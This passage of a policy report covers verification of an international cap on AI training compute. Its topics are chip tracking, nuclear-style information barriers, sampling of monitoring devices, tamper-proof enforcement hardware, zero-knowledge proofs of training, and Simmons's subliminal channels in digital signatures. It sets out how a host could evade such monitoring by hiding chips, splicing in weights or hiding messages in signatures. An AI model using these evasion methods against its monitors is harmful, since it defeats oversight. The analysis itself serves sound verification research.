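The requirement does weaken Nvidia's assurances about the future. Nvidia at first offered the software as an optional service. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia then had to join its monitoring programme to qualify as official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The requirement for foreign neoclouds goes further. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia's chief executive wrote that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully". Nvidia has also created an intelligence team with previous government experience to work with the American national security community. Any large American company might do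 the same under this much pressure from Congress, but a Chinese official could fairly conclude that Nvidia will keep its promises only as long as American law allows.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that the bill rules out the worst outcomes. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware. But the clause it cites says only that the act may not be construed as requiring such features. The clause does not forbid manufacturers to add them, and it would not stop Congress from requiring them in a later law.

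### The chips that an American root of trust would miss

Even if Beijing dropped its objections and let inspectors rely on the root of trust in Nvidia's chips, the inspectors would learn little about most new data centres in China. The Standard reports that Nvidia said in August 2026 that its revenue from Chinese data centres was near zero. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the company then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products there in the quarter to 25 October, but that its forecast for the following quarter assumes no such revenue. New Chinese data centres that buy their chips legally will therefore have to use mostly domestic ones. The roots of trust in those chips belong to Huawei or other Chinese companies, and Washington would have as much reason to distrust them as Beijing had to distrust the H20.

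Although the $2.4 billion was only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue that quarter, it would pay for 80,000 chips at $30,000 each, the price implied by Baker and colleagues' estimate for replacing H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, these chips could perform about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month, roughly double the largest known training runs of 2024. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could perform about 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> in the same time. Inspectors would therefore need to check American chips in China, but checking those chips alone would not be enough.

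China also has the chips it bought in earlier years. Many of these are H20s or other Hopper chips, so Nvidia's current service could not attest them. Inspectors would have to count them in person or find another way to monitor them. These chips will matter less as they age and as Chinese companies install newer ones.

Smuggled chips are harder to bring into a treaty. Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, helped move about $12 billion of Nvidia processors to China between March 2024 and June 2025. At $30,000 each, that would be 400,000 chips, or fewer if the total included more expensive models or complete servers. The allegation remains unproven. The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators* reports that Huang said he did not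 believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating, although he told senators on 3 December that he believed chips were being smuggled into China. A smuggled chip still has Nvidia's root of trust, but its owner has a strong reason to keep it from reporting. To declare these chips, China would have to reveal purchases that broke American law, and it might demand an amnesty first.

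Rented chips are the largest qualification. Chinese companies have trained models in data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where an American root of trust could cover the hardware without Beijing's consent. Inspectors would still need the data centre's records to know which jobs were Chinese. In mid-November 2026 Washington issued rules barring advanced American chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is four to seven times the annual rate of Nvidia's last licensed sales to China, although some of the affected data centres presumably also serve other customers. Nvidia expects no overall loss because it has enough other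 buyers waiting.

If the new rules work, they will push Chinese companies further towards domestic chips. Huang has argued that sales bans have this effect. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but his reasoning is sound for verification, because the fewer American chips Chinese users have, the less Chinese computing Washington could verify through them. An agreement that included China would need checks that also work on Huawei's chips, and that Washington could trust without trusting Huawei.

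## Building verification devices that both sides can trust

Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. If a treaty obliged a state to dismantle some of its warheads, inspectors would want to confirm that the containers held real warheads. All nuclear weapons contain radioactive material, so a radiation detector can help identify them. However, a good measurement also reveals the amount and arrangement of the plutonium or enriched uranium inside, which every nuclear state treats as highly sensitive. The host therefore cannot let inspectors read the detector, but the inspectors have little reason to trust the host's own reading.

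One option is a machine that measures the weapon and displays only a verdict. But a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design one "that always gives you a green light", as Alexander Glaser of Princeton University explains in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019).

### How an information barrier works

A machine of this kind is called an information barrier. The host places a closed container beside a detector, which records gamma rays and sometimes neutrons from the container. A computer inside a protected enclosure calculates a few properties from the data and compares them with limits the parties have negotiated. Only the results leave the enclosure, usually as red or green lights. One American system, described in *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, also shut itself down if anyone tried to breach the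 barrier.

The Russian-built system described in *AVNG system objectives and concept* tested whether a container held plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kg, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons. A container with 4 kg at a ratio of 0.06 and one with 3 kg at 0.05 would both produce three green lights, so inspectors could not work out the actual figures. They also could not tell a warhead from any other lump of weapons-grade plutonium above 2 kg.

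The alternative is to compare the item with a stored recording, or template, of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might pick that warhead at random from a deployed missile. Comparing against a template works with simpler detectors and takes minutes instead of hours, according to Kütt and Glaser (2019) in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*. But the template is secret, and somebody has to keep it safe between inspections.

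With either method, the host must confirm that the device leaks nothing (certification), and the inspecting party must confirm that the lights reflect a real measurement (authentication). Ideally, the inspecting party would take the device home afterwards and dismantle it, but the host would refuse because a device that has measured a warhead may still contain the data.

### What the laboratories built

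The Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, came closest to using such devices. Russia and the United States wanted to place plutonium from their weapons programmes under permanent monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) while some of it was still in classified shapes. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the working group first looked for an instrument that was physically incapable of extracting secrets. It found none and settled for pass-or-fail tests behind information barriers. It also limited its goal to confirming that a container held weapons-grade plutonium, without trying to prove that the plutonium came from a warhead.

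The group reported in 2002 that it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. By then, a separate American–Russian agreement on plutonium had drawn attention away from the initiative, and the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in it. They declared it a success and left any agreements with the IAEA for later. Shea ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, so he may be inclined to blame politicians more than equipment, but the group's report supports him.

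The initiative's main prototype, the AVNG, took several more years. All three parties contributed to its initial design, the United States paid for the system, and a Russian weapons institute in Sarov built it, according to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019). *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes how the designers tried to make its results believable. In an open mode, the AVNG displayed its full measurements of unclassified plutonium with known properties, so that observers could check its accuracy. In the secure mode, it showed only the lights.

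A dishonest builder could make such a machine give correct results in the open mode and false ones in the secure mode. The AVNG therefore had two computers. The first took the measurements and received no signal about which mode the system was in. It passed its results to the second, which controlled the mode and could send nothing back. This made the measurement itself harder to falsify, but inspectors would still have had to examine the second computer closely, because it did receive the mode signal.

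When the institute demonstrated the AVNG in June 2009, the American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area. They followed the tests by telephone and watched the video each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they gave the operators unpredictable objects to display, such as an airline baggage tag, and asked them at set times to smile and wave at the camera. They also chose which plutonium sample to measure next. Thron and colleagues, an American and Russian team, say these precautions increased the observers' confidence, but authentication will generally not produce certainty. The initiative that the AVNG was meant to serve had also ended seven years before the demonstration, so there was no agreement in which to use it.

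In 2007 the United Kingdom and Norway began the first joint project of this kind between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. The two governments told a 2010 treaty conference that they wanted a simple and relatively inexpensive barrier (United Nations, 2010). In their first exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear state. British scientists could not show Norwegians how to recognise a warhead without spreading weapons knowledge, so the first device detected cobalt-60, a stand-in that revealed no secrets. A second device measured the ratio of plutonium isotopes. The project was for research and training, and neither government was negotiating a treaty that needed the device.

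Kütt and Glaser wrote in 2019 that thirty years of research had not produced a device that satisfied both a host measuring classified items and an inspecting party that wanted high confidence in the result. Advocates of AI verification sometimes claim that decades of arms control talks never produced a chip design that both sides trusted, which suggests that negotiators tried to agree on a chip and failed. In fact, the work took place largely in laboratories, and the prototypes that Kütt and Glaser list mostly used ordinary commercial processors. Russian and American engineers were also able to agree on the design of a whole system, the AVNG. The record is therefore good evidence that mutual trust in electronics is hard to achieve, but weak evidence that it is impossible, because no government has needed a finished device badly enough to find out.

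### Joint and open designs

If engineers from both sides design a device together, each side can demand a reason for every component, so a designer who wants to add a backdoor has to justify it to suspicious colleagues. *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design* (Luke, 2010) concludes that adversaries can work this way, but that the AVNG took much too long. The engineers met twice a year in the early stages and spoke monthly, but high staff turnover, budgets and policymakers all caused delays.

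Luke also warns against developing information barriers in the abstract, because designers cannot protect a secret until they know which measurement might reveal it. This suggests that governments should agree on at least the outline of an AI treaty before they commission the equipment to verify it.

Even if both sides design the device together, they still have to decide who builds it. Luke assumes that the host will supply it, since the host has its own safety and security rules for anything that enters a nuclear facility. The inspecting party then knows the design but does not know whether the device matches it.

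Publishing the design has the same limitation. Anyone can read the software and circuit diagrams of the later British–Norwegian device, but they cannot tell whether a particular copy matches them. Open designs also tend to include proprietary parts. Kütt and Glaser's first prototype ran open-source software on a commercial board whose processor and circuit layout were proprietary.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, see open projects such as OpenTitan, a published design for a root of trust, as a good basis for an international standard. They think experts can check existing firmware and logic fairly well. They are less confident about tamper-resistant casings, which have no comparable mathematical checks, and propose that the parties design those together from scratch.

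### A copy from each side

Another approach is to use two devices instead of one that both sides trust. In one version that Aarne and Petrie describe, all data passes through two processors built to the same specification, one by each bloc. If their outputs differ, the system locks. A backdoor in the American processor could not change the result unless the Chinese one had a matching backdoor. A third state could rely on the pair even if it trusted neither maker, as long as it believed they would not collude.

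The weak point is the part that compares the processors' outputs. Both sides have to trust it and its casing, though it can be far simpler than the processors. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several casings, each made by a different bloc. A lock that closes whenever the outputs differ also lets either processor's maker halt the system by causing a mismatch. This would interrupt verification if the device only reports, but it would stop the host's work if the device controls the AI chips.

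Two processors are most useful for exact calculations, where untampered copies should produce identical results. Two radiation detectors or power meters will never give exactly the same reading, so the parties would need to allow some difference, which a cheat could exploit.

### Random selection

*Random selection as a confidence building tool* explains that a host who controls an instrument also controls its data. To address this, the host can supply many identical devices and let the inspecting party choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle. The host can check every device for leaks before the selection, and has no reason to keep the ones that go home because they have never measured anything secret. Geelhood (2001) lists private testing of duplicate or randomly selected systems among the ways to authenticate equipment. In an inspection exercise described by the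 UK government (2012), the host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment but agreed to random selection.

Suppose a data-centre operator installs 10,000 monitoring devices and secretly alters 50 of them, or 0.5%. The chance that a single random examination misses an altered device is 0.995. After *n* examinations, the chance of having found at least one is roughly

1 − 0.995<sup>*n*</sup>

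With 600 examinations, this is 95%. The number needed depends heavily on how many devices the host has altered:

| Altered devices out of 10,000 | Examinations for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 500 | about 60 |
| 100 | about 300 |
| 50 | about 600 |
| 5 | about 4,500 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Sampling is therefore good at detecting large-scale cheating but poor at detecting a few altered devices. The Trilateral Initiative accepted this limit. Shea reports that its working group set sample sizes to detect the diversion of about 1% of the monitored stock, reasoning that a smaller diversion would not change the strategic balance.

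A similar argument applies to a cap on training runs. If each of the 10,000 devices monitors eight AI chips, a host that wants to hide the work of 5,000 chips has to alter 625 devices, and examining fewer than 50 devices would give a 95% chance of finding an altered one. But if a single device monitors the only cable out of a building, altering that device may be enough to hide the work.

The calculation assumes that examiners will recognise any altered device they examine. If they notice the alteration only one time in ten, the chance of success after 600 examinations falls from 95% to about 26%. If their methods cannot detect it, they could examine all 10,000 devices and find nothing. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without changing its visible circuit layout, by altering the chemical treatment of some transistors.

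Sampling also does not help against a flaw that every copy shares, because comparing the devices with each other, or with an approved reference copy, would only show that they match. Someone has to find the flaw in the design itself, and examining 600 copies is no more useful than examining one.

Random selection works best with cheap, simple devices. Destroying 600 H100s to examine them would cost $18 million at $30,000 each, and each chip contains about 80 billion transistors. The parties also have to guard the selected devices until they install them, or the host could replace them after the draw.

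### Old processors

Kütt and Glaser chose the 6502, a processor from the 1970s that ran many early home computers. With 4,237 transistors, it is simple enough to understand completely. Enthusiasts have photographed it, reconstructed its circuit and built a large working replica out of individual transistors. It is also so old that it is hard to believe its designers hid a flaw in it to defeat warhead inspections that nobody had yet planned.

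The two researchers built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer that contains a 6502, and two circuit cards of their own. The computer sorts 262,144 gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compares the count in each band, *M*, with the count in the template, *T*:

χ² = sum of (*M* − *T*)² ÷ *T* over the 12 bands

If a band holds 10,000 counts in the template and 10,300 in the new measurement, it adds 9 to the total. The item passes if the total stays below a limit that the parties negotiate. Kütt and Glaser took 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, and the totals clearly separated the two. At the count rates they expect in a real inspection, a measurement would take two to three minutes.

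Kütt and Glaser call their device a proof of concept, and some gaps in trust remain. Factories still make the 6502 chip, so a host could have a modified version produced today and pass it off as an old one. They planned to look for ways to confirm a chip's age, or to compare its circuit with the known design under an X-ray microscope. The device also used a chip that converts the detector's signal into numbers, and a commercial power module, which they think separate parts could replace.

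Such a processor could do very little in a data centre. A fast network cable between AI servers carries 400 gigabits a second, or 50,000 bytes for every tick of the Apple's clock. But the processor could easily add up the readings of a power meter. The slowness would even reassure the host, because a meter that takes one reading a second can record almost nothing about the algorithms running.

### Devices in the data centre

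Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties would be no worse than those that nuclear arms control managed. That preparation includes developing private and secure ways to check hardware, a task the warhead laboratories left unfinished. The American–Russian treaties in his review relied mostly on satellites and simple measurements during visits, so the comparison is more encouraging for on-site inspections than for sealed electronic devices.

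The AI problem is easier in one respect, because a model's weights are too large to leak quickly through a slow channel. The mass of plutonium in a warhead is a single number, so even a tiny leak could reveal it. A model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte, which would need about 250 years to leak through a hidden channel at 1,000 bits a second. But a valuable idea for an algorithm might fit on one page and leak in under a minute, and a command to shut down the data centre would be even shorter.

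Baker and colleagues propose attaching two kinds of device to existing chips. Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors would show how busy the chips were. Because both devices are separate from the AI chips, they would work with Nvidia's and Huawei's products. However, Baker and colleagues say the strongest versions of the tap would need changes to the hardware around the chips.

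Sensor totals can mislead inspectors if the host exaggerates how much work a job required. Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days and the host attributes all of that time to a single training run. If better software could have finished the run in 25 days, the host could have used the other five days, or 1.2 million chip-hours, for undeclared work. At 40% of peak speed, that is about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The inspecting party therefore needs a good estimate of how efficiently the host could have worked, which Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems.

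A tap requires the host to accept a device with access to some of its most sensitive traffic. The inspecting party has to accept that the device will spend years in the host's building, and trust that no other cable bypasses it. A piece of glass can split the light in an optical cable and send an identical signal to a computer belonging to each side, which avoids the need for electronics that both sides trust. The inspecting party's computer is allowed to send out only short fingerprints of the data. The host can check these against its own calculations, but any signature attached to a fingerprint could carry a hidden message. The host also has to keep the inspecting party's computer sealed in permanently, because it has received all the traffic on the cable.

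In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. They listed manufacturing suitable taps and sensors, and analyzing the data from them, as open challenges.

### A jointly checked data centre

The taps and sensors collect evidence that neither side can show the other in full. Harack and colleagues would therefore combine narrow-purpose devices in each data centre with their neutral data centre. Computers in the neutral centre would re-run random segments of the declared work and release only a verdict, so the facility would in effect be an information barrier.

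If the host had falsified 1% of its segments, repeating 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of exposing it. The facility can be much smaller than the data centres it checks, because repeating 1% of the work of 10,000 chips takes about 100 chips of the same kind. Two states can guard 100 chips more easily than millions.

The small scale also makes it less important that nobody can fully examine an advanced chip. The parties could run each segment on an American and a Chinese chip and require the results to match. A chip with a backdoor could not leak much from a sealed room that releases only a verdict. But different chips round numbers differently, and over a long calculation the differences add up. The parties would have to tolerate small discrepancies without letting a cheat use them to hide other work. Baker and colleagues also want tests for code and data that a host has designed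 to defeat a partial re-run.

This arrangement is probably more acceptable to a distrustful state than a rival's chip, because each side can watch construction, supply some of the equipment and post its own guards. The host still has to send its secrets to a building where its rival is present. For a commercial model, encryption and a sealed room may be enough to reassure the host. An intelligence agency would be much harder to persuade, and Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that future treaties may have to cover such users.

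Harack and colleagues estimate that this combination would take five years, without relying on speculative advances in technology. The AVNG, which tested three properties of plutonium, took longer than that, although it had far less political support than their estimate assumes.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), would enforce a treaty's rules as well as check compliance. It would place an additional processor beside the AI chip in a tamper-proof casing. The processor would monitor the instructions and data entering and leaving the chip, and block work that breaks the rules, such as a training run above the cap. According to *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), it would do this locally, so it would not need to report on the host's work to anyone. If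 someone tried to open the casing, the chip would disable itself. The full design would be public.

The parties could change the rules through firmware updates, each of which would need the approval of an agreed number of states. This removes the power that a single maker has over its own chips. If the chips keep working under the old rules until the parties agree on new ones, a state that refuses to sign can block a change but cannot cut anyone off, as it could under joint control of monthly licences. The rules might instead be set to expire, to make sure that everyone installs urgent corrections, but then a state could again shut down a rival's data centres by refusing to sign.

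The host has to accept a device that can stop its computers and trust that no coalition of other states will ever gather enough votes to use it unfairly. It also risks losing an expensive chip if an accident or a faulty sensor looks like tampering. The inspecting party has to trust that the casing can withstand years of attacks by a state's laboratories. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that manufacturers have protected cryptographic processors in this way for over two decades, but those products were not used to secure thousands of chips in a hostile government's buildings.

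Aarne and Petrie propose that rival blocs build some of the parts for each other. China could make the casings for chips in American data centres, and the United States could make those for chips in China, since each would want the casings it supplies to be hard to open. Aarne and Petrie reject this arrangement for the processor inside, because its maker could hide a flaw that restricted the other side's chips.

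They think states could introduce a basic version relatively quickly, but that early versions would probably be improvised for particular chips and might not even be designed to satisfy a rival. A trustworthy version would need an international body to set the standard, oversee factories and keep a register of older chips without the device. A British government research agency commissioned their study and employs Ammann, who helped write the series that includes it, so these estimates come from people who want the technology to succeed.

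## What cryptographic proofs remove from the need for trust

A cryptographic proof lets the host do all the work on its own computers and still convince a rival, because the rival can check the result without trusting the machine that produced it. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, note that the guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions rather than trust in a chip vendor. Suppose the data centre in China has finished a training run and the host claims it stayed under a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The United States wants confirmation, but China will not hand over the weights or the training data.

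### Committing to the training record

The host first runs its records through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, typically 32 bytes long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint under a good hash function, so a host that has published a fingerprint cannot later swap the file undetected. The host also mixes a random number into each record before hashing it, because otherwise the inspecting party could guess a likely record, hash it and see whether the fingerprints match.

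A training run produces many records, which the host can arrange in a Merkle tree. The host hashes each record to get a short fingerprint, hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats until one remains. Publishing it commits the host to every record in the tree. To reveal one record out of a million, the host supplies the record and 20 other fingerprints (640 bytes), and anyone can recompute the final fingerprint and check that it matches the published one.

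*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes that the host commit to its data, starting weights and training procedure before the run, and publish fingerprints of intermediate results at every step. If the host committed only at the end, it could pick whichever record looked best.

### From a commitment to a proof

The host still has to show that the committed record obeys the rule. To show compliance with the cap, it would prove that it knows a record matching the published fingerprint, that every step follows the committed procedure, and that the operations add up to less than 10<sup>25</sup>. For an ordinary model, the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the model's weights and tokens are the words or word fragments it trains on. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens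 would need about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The proof would confirm that the total is below the cap without revealing the number of parameters or tokens.

The host's software rewrites the computation as a very large set of equations, which the inspecting party tests at random. A common method called sumcheck lets the inspecting party check a claim that many terms add up to a given value, such as the sums in the matrix multiplications that make up most of an AI model's work. In each round, the inspecting party sends a random number and the host answers with a simple polynomial that must agree with its previous answer. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 2<sup>40</sup> terms (about a trillion) takes 40 rounds.

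A host that starts with a false total has to keep giving false answers. It escapes only if a random number happens to land where a false polynomial and the true one agree. The chance of this is at most

rounds × degree of the polynomials ÷ number of possible random values

With 40 rounds, polynomials of degree 2 and 2<sup>124</sup> possible values, the chance is about 4 in 10<sup>36</sup>.

The host can also derive the random numbers itself by hashing everything it has sent so far. This removes the need for back-and-forth, and a third state can check the proof years later. To protect its secrets, the host masks the values it reveals with random numbers of its own.

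### Which guarantee protects whom

Completeness means that an honest host with a true claim can produce a proof that an honest checker accepts, which protects a compliant host from looking like a cheat. Soundness protects the inspecting party, because a host has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. Zero knowledge protects the host's secrets, because the checker learns nothing except that the claim is true.

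*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the trainer may cheat in any way but that the auditor reports the result truthfully. The second assumption is too strong between rival states, since an inspector could call a valid proof invalid. If anyone can check the proof, the host can answer the accusation by giving the proof to other governments.

Completeness can be difficult to achieve in practice. To avoid the rounding differences that AI chips produce, most proof systems replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Song (2026) warns in *FlashProve-Next* that the two versions diverge on long texts, and that an honest company then cannot produce a proof. An honest state with the same problem would appear to have cheated.

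The host could use the whole-number version from the start, with some loss of quality. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) found that such a version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original at 86% of positions in a standard test. Solberg's proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak the committed weights.

### What a host could prove today

Checking a proof takes little computation. Solberg's checker needs 19 to 56 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor, so even a state without AI chips could run it. Producing the proof takes far more computation, and the amount depends heavily on the claim. *VeriLoRA* (2025) measured it for fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with a little further training. FlashProve, a system from the American company Anthropic, handles the largest model in the table, though that model uses only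 about 16 billion of its parameters for each token.

| Claim | Parameters | Time to prove on one chip | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The committed model processed a 2,048-token text correctly | 13 billion | 803 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| The committed model processed 4,096 tokens correctly (not zero-knowledge) | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
| The committed model chose this token after a 1,024-token text | 400 billion | about 9 seconds, in batches | Solberg, on FlashProve |
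| The committed model reached this score on the auditor's test | 13 billion | 131 seconds, for the main operations | Liang and colleagues |
| One step of fine-tuning followed the rules | 13 billion | 249 seconds | *VeriLoRA* |

A state could therefore receive a proof that a particular model gave a particular answer, which would help with rules on deployment. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Per parameter and token, they are 40 to 64 times faster than those of zkLLM, the 2024 system in the first row.

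Methods that need less computation give up some protection. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that commits to all of a model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals only some of them. The proof includes the weights along the revealed path, which a host might refuse to show a rival.

A test score is less useful for verifying the cap. Liang and colleagues make the trainer commit to its model before the auditor chooses the test, so the trainer cannot tailor the model to the questions. They leave the training process out of the proof, which reduces the computation required, but the proof then cannot show how many operations the training took. Their system also guards against a trainer that wants to inflate its score, whereas a host hiding a breach might commit to a weak model and keep a stronger one elsewhere.

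Nobody has demonstrated a proof for a complete training run of a leading model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is long, often randomised, and far more complex than a single use of the model. Proving a fine-tuning step takes about 1,000 times as long as performing it. For full training, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that the proof would take about 500,000 times as long as the training itself. At that rate, the chips that completed a 30-day run would need about 41,000 years to prove it.

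Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only the training steps that an inspector selects at random. The host would store its weights for the last 100 steps, about 81 terabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters, and repeat a step when challenged. They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of training and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They have not measured a working system. The design does not yet cover training across several data centres, or models that use only some of their parameters at a time, such as the one FlashProve handles. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, still lists evidence about training compute as a direction for future research.

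The number of samples needed also depends on who selects them. If the host derives them by hashing its own record, it can alter the record slightly and try again until the selection misses the false parts. Song allows for 2<sup>64</sup> attempts. Catching a host that falsified half of one category of work then takes 105 samples from that category, and catching one that falsified a tenth takes 691. An inspector who chose the samples after the host had committed to its record would need far fewer.

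### The record and the real run

Washington and Beijing can check the same proof with their own software, so neither has to trust the other's. But a proof covers only the record the host committed to. A host could use 9,500 of its 10,000 chips to train a forbidden model and the other 500 for a small permitted run. If it committed only to the small run, its proof would still be valid.

Song acknowledges that a proof shows that the prover holds a valid record, but not which chip did what. Song considers this harmless for a commercial service because producing a valid record afterwards costs at least as much as doing the work honestly. This reasoning does not apply to a state, which may be willing to pay for a second, innocent run to hide a breach.

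The inspecting party therefore needs physical evidence from the data centre. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would use a network tap, owned by the inspecting party, to fingerprint the traffic between servers. The host would then have to show that its committed record would have produced the same traffic. The tap cannot capture traffic inside a server, and the comparison requires exactly repeatable training, which slowed a test on eight chips by 1.6–8.2%. They also describe a version that uses signed reports from network cards. States could introduce it sooner, but it is weaker against an adversary who tampers with firmware or the supply chain. With either version, inspectors would still have to account for the chips' remaining hours.

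A host could also train on undeclared chips and paste the improved weights into the declared run between two steps. In a run of a million steps, only one would be false, and an inspector who tested 300 at random would have a 0.03% chance of picking it. Inspectors could instead focus on steps with unusually large weight changes, but the host would then have to prove the size of every change.

### Undeclared chips

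A proof covers only what the host declares, so the inspecting party needs inspectors, intelligence, or access to the supply chain to find undeclared chips. Scher and Thiergart expect tracking chips to work better than searching for secret buildings, partly because few companies make the chips.

Wasil and colleagues suggest monitoring electricity use, customs records and large payments, and inspecting chip factories to confirm how much they produce. A host could evade some of these checks by putting a data centre inside a power plant or by making chips at home. As China relies more on domestic chips, customs records will reveal less and factory inspections will matter more.

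Cryptography can help check that chips the host has declared idle really are idle. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a proposal to do this by checking the chips' memory. The inspecting party could, for example, fill a chip's memory with random data, leaving little room for a model, and ask for parts of the data back at short notice to check that the chip still holds it.

### The software

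Someone has to translate the treaty's rule into equations, and an error there can make a false claim provable. Many systems calculate modulo a prime number, so totals return to zero when they reach that prime. Solberg uses the prime 2,130,706,433. Without safeguards, a count of 2,130,706,438 operations would look the same as a count of 5, and a host could exceed a cap while its equations showed a tiny total. Solberg prevents this by proving that every quantity stays within set limits.

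The programs that implement a protocol can contain mistakes even after its mathematics has been reviewed. Anthropic's researchers used a computer to verify the proofs of FlashProve's soundness, completeness and zero knowledge, but according to Solberg they have only tested the programs that implement it. The parties could publish one specification and each write their own checker, so that neither had to run the other's code. They would also need a joint technical body to approve the equations and settle cases where the two checkers gave different results.

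### Primitives and parameters

Every proof depends on basic cryptographic building blocks, such as hash functions and elliptic curves. A state that secretly knew how to break one could forge proofs that everyone else accepted. China has some reason to worry about this, because an American standard once recommended Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator with suspicious constants.

Some proof systems also need public parameters computed from a secret, and anyone who keeps the secret can forge proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested sampled proofs on a 70-billion-parameter model, using public parameters that the researchers generated locally. Locally generated parameters are fine for measuring speed, but a rival state could not rely on the proofs. Other systems need no such secret. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies one of these to a model from the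 Chinese company DeepSeek.

A state that distrusts elliptic curves can also ask for commitments based on hash functions. When Xia and colleagues made this change for one block of a model, the proof became about seven times larger but took a third less time to produce. They also changed the underlying number system, which may explain part of the difference. The parties would still have to agree on the hash function.

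### Simmons and the hidden message

During the Cold War, Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on a similar conflict between authenticity and secrecy. American negotiators wanted to place seismic sensors on Soviet soil to detect banned nuclear tests. The United States had to know that the data came from its sensors. The Soviet Union, as host, wanted to read every message and be sure that nothing else was hidden in it, which ruled out encrypting the data.

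One solution was to send each reading in plain form, followed by a code computed with a secret key that was stored in the sensor and known to the Americans. The Soviets could read the measurement but could not check whether the code also carried a hidden message. The Americans could disclose each key after it expired, but by then any hidden message would have arrived. They could also have used the key to fabricate evidence of a test, and no third country could have distinguished it from a real reading.

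Public-key signatures largely remove the need for the host and the inspecting party to trust each other not to forge sensor data. The sensor signs each reading, and the host can check the signature before letting the message out but cannot forge one. If the private key never leaves the sensor, the inspecting party cannot forge one either. The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses digital signatures to authenticate its data. The United States, Russia and China all host stations, although the treaty has not entered into force.

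The remaining flaw is that many signature schemes allow more than one valid signature for the same message, so the choice of signature can carry hidden information. Simmons discovered this in 1978 and later called such a hidden path a subliminal channel. The United States, the host in this case, was then considering a way to show the Soviet Union how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify a silo, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024.

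The Digital Signature Algorithm, an American standard from the 1990s, shows how a channel works. For each message the signer picks a fresh random number *k*, computes a number *r* from it, and then calculates

*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *xr*) mod *q*

where *h* is the message's fingerprint, *x* the private key and *q* a fixed prime. The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who knows *x* can recover *k*:

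*k* = *s*<sup>−1</sup>(*h* + *xr*) mod *q*

A manufacturer that kept a copy of *x* could therefore make the sensor use an encrypted message in place of *k*. In the original version of the standard, each signature could carry up to about 160 hidden bits, and the host would see only a valid signature. Even without a copy of *x*, a manufacturer could program the sensor to try different values of *k* until the last few bits of the signature matched the bits it wanted to send, which would take about 1,000 tries for ten bits.

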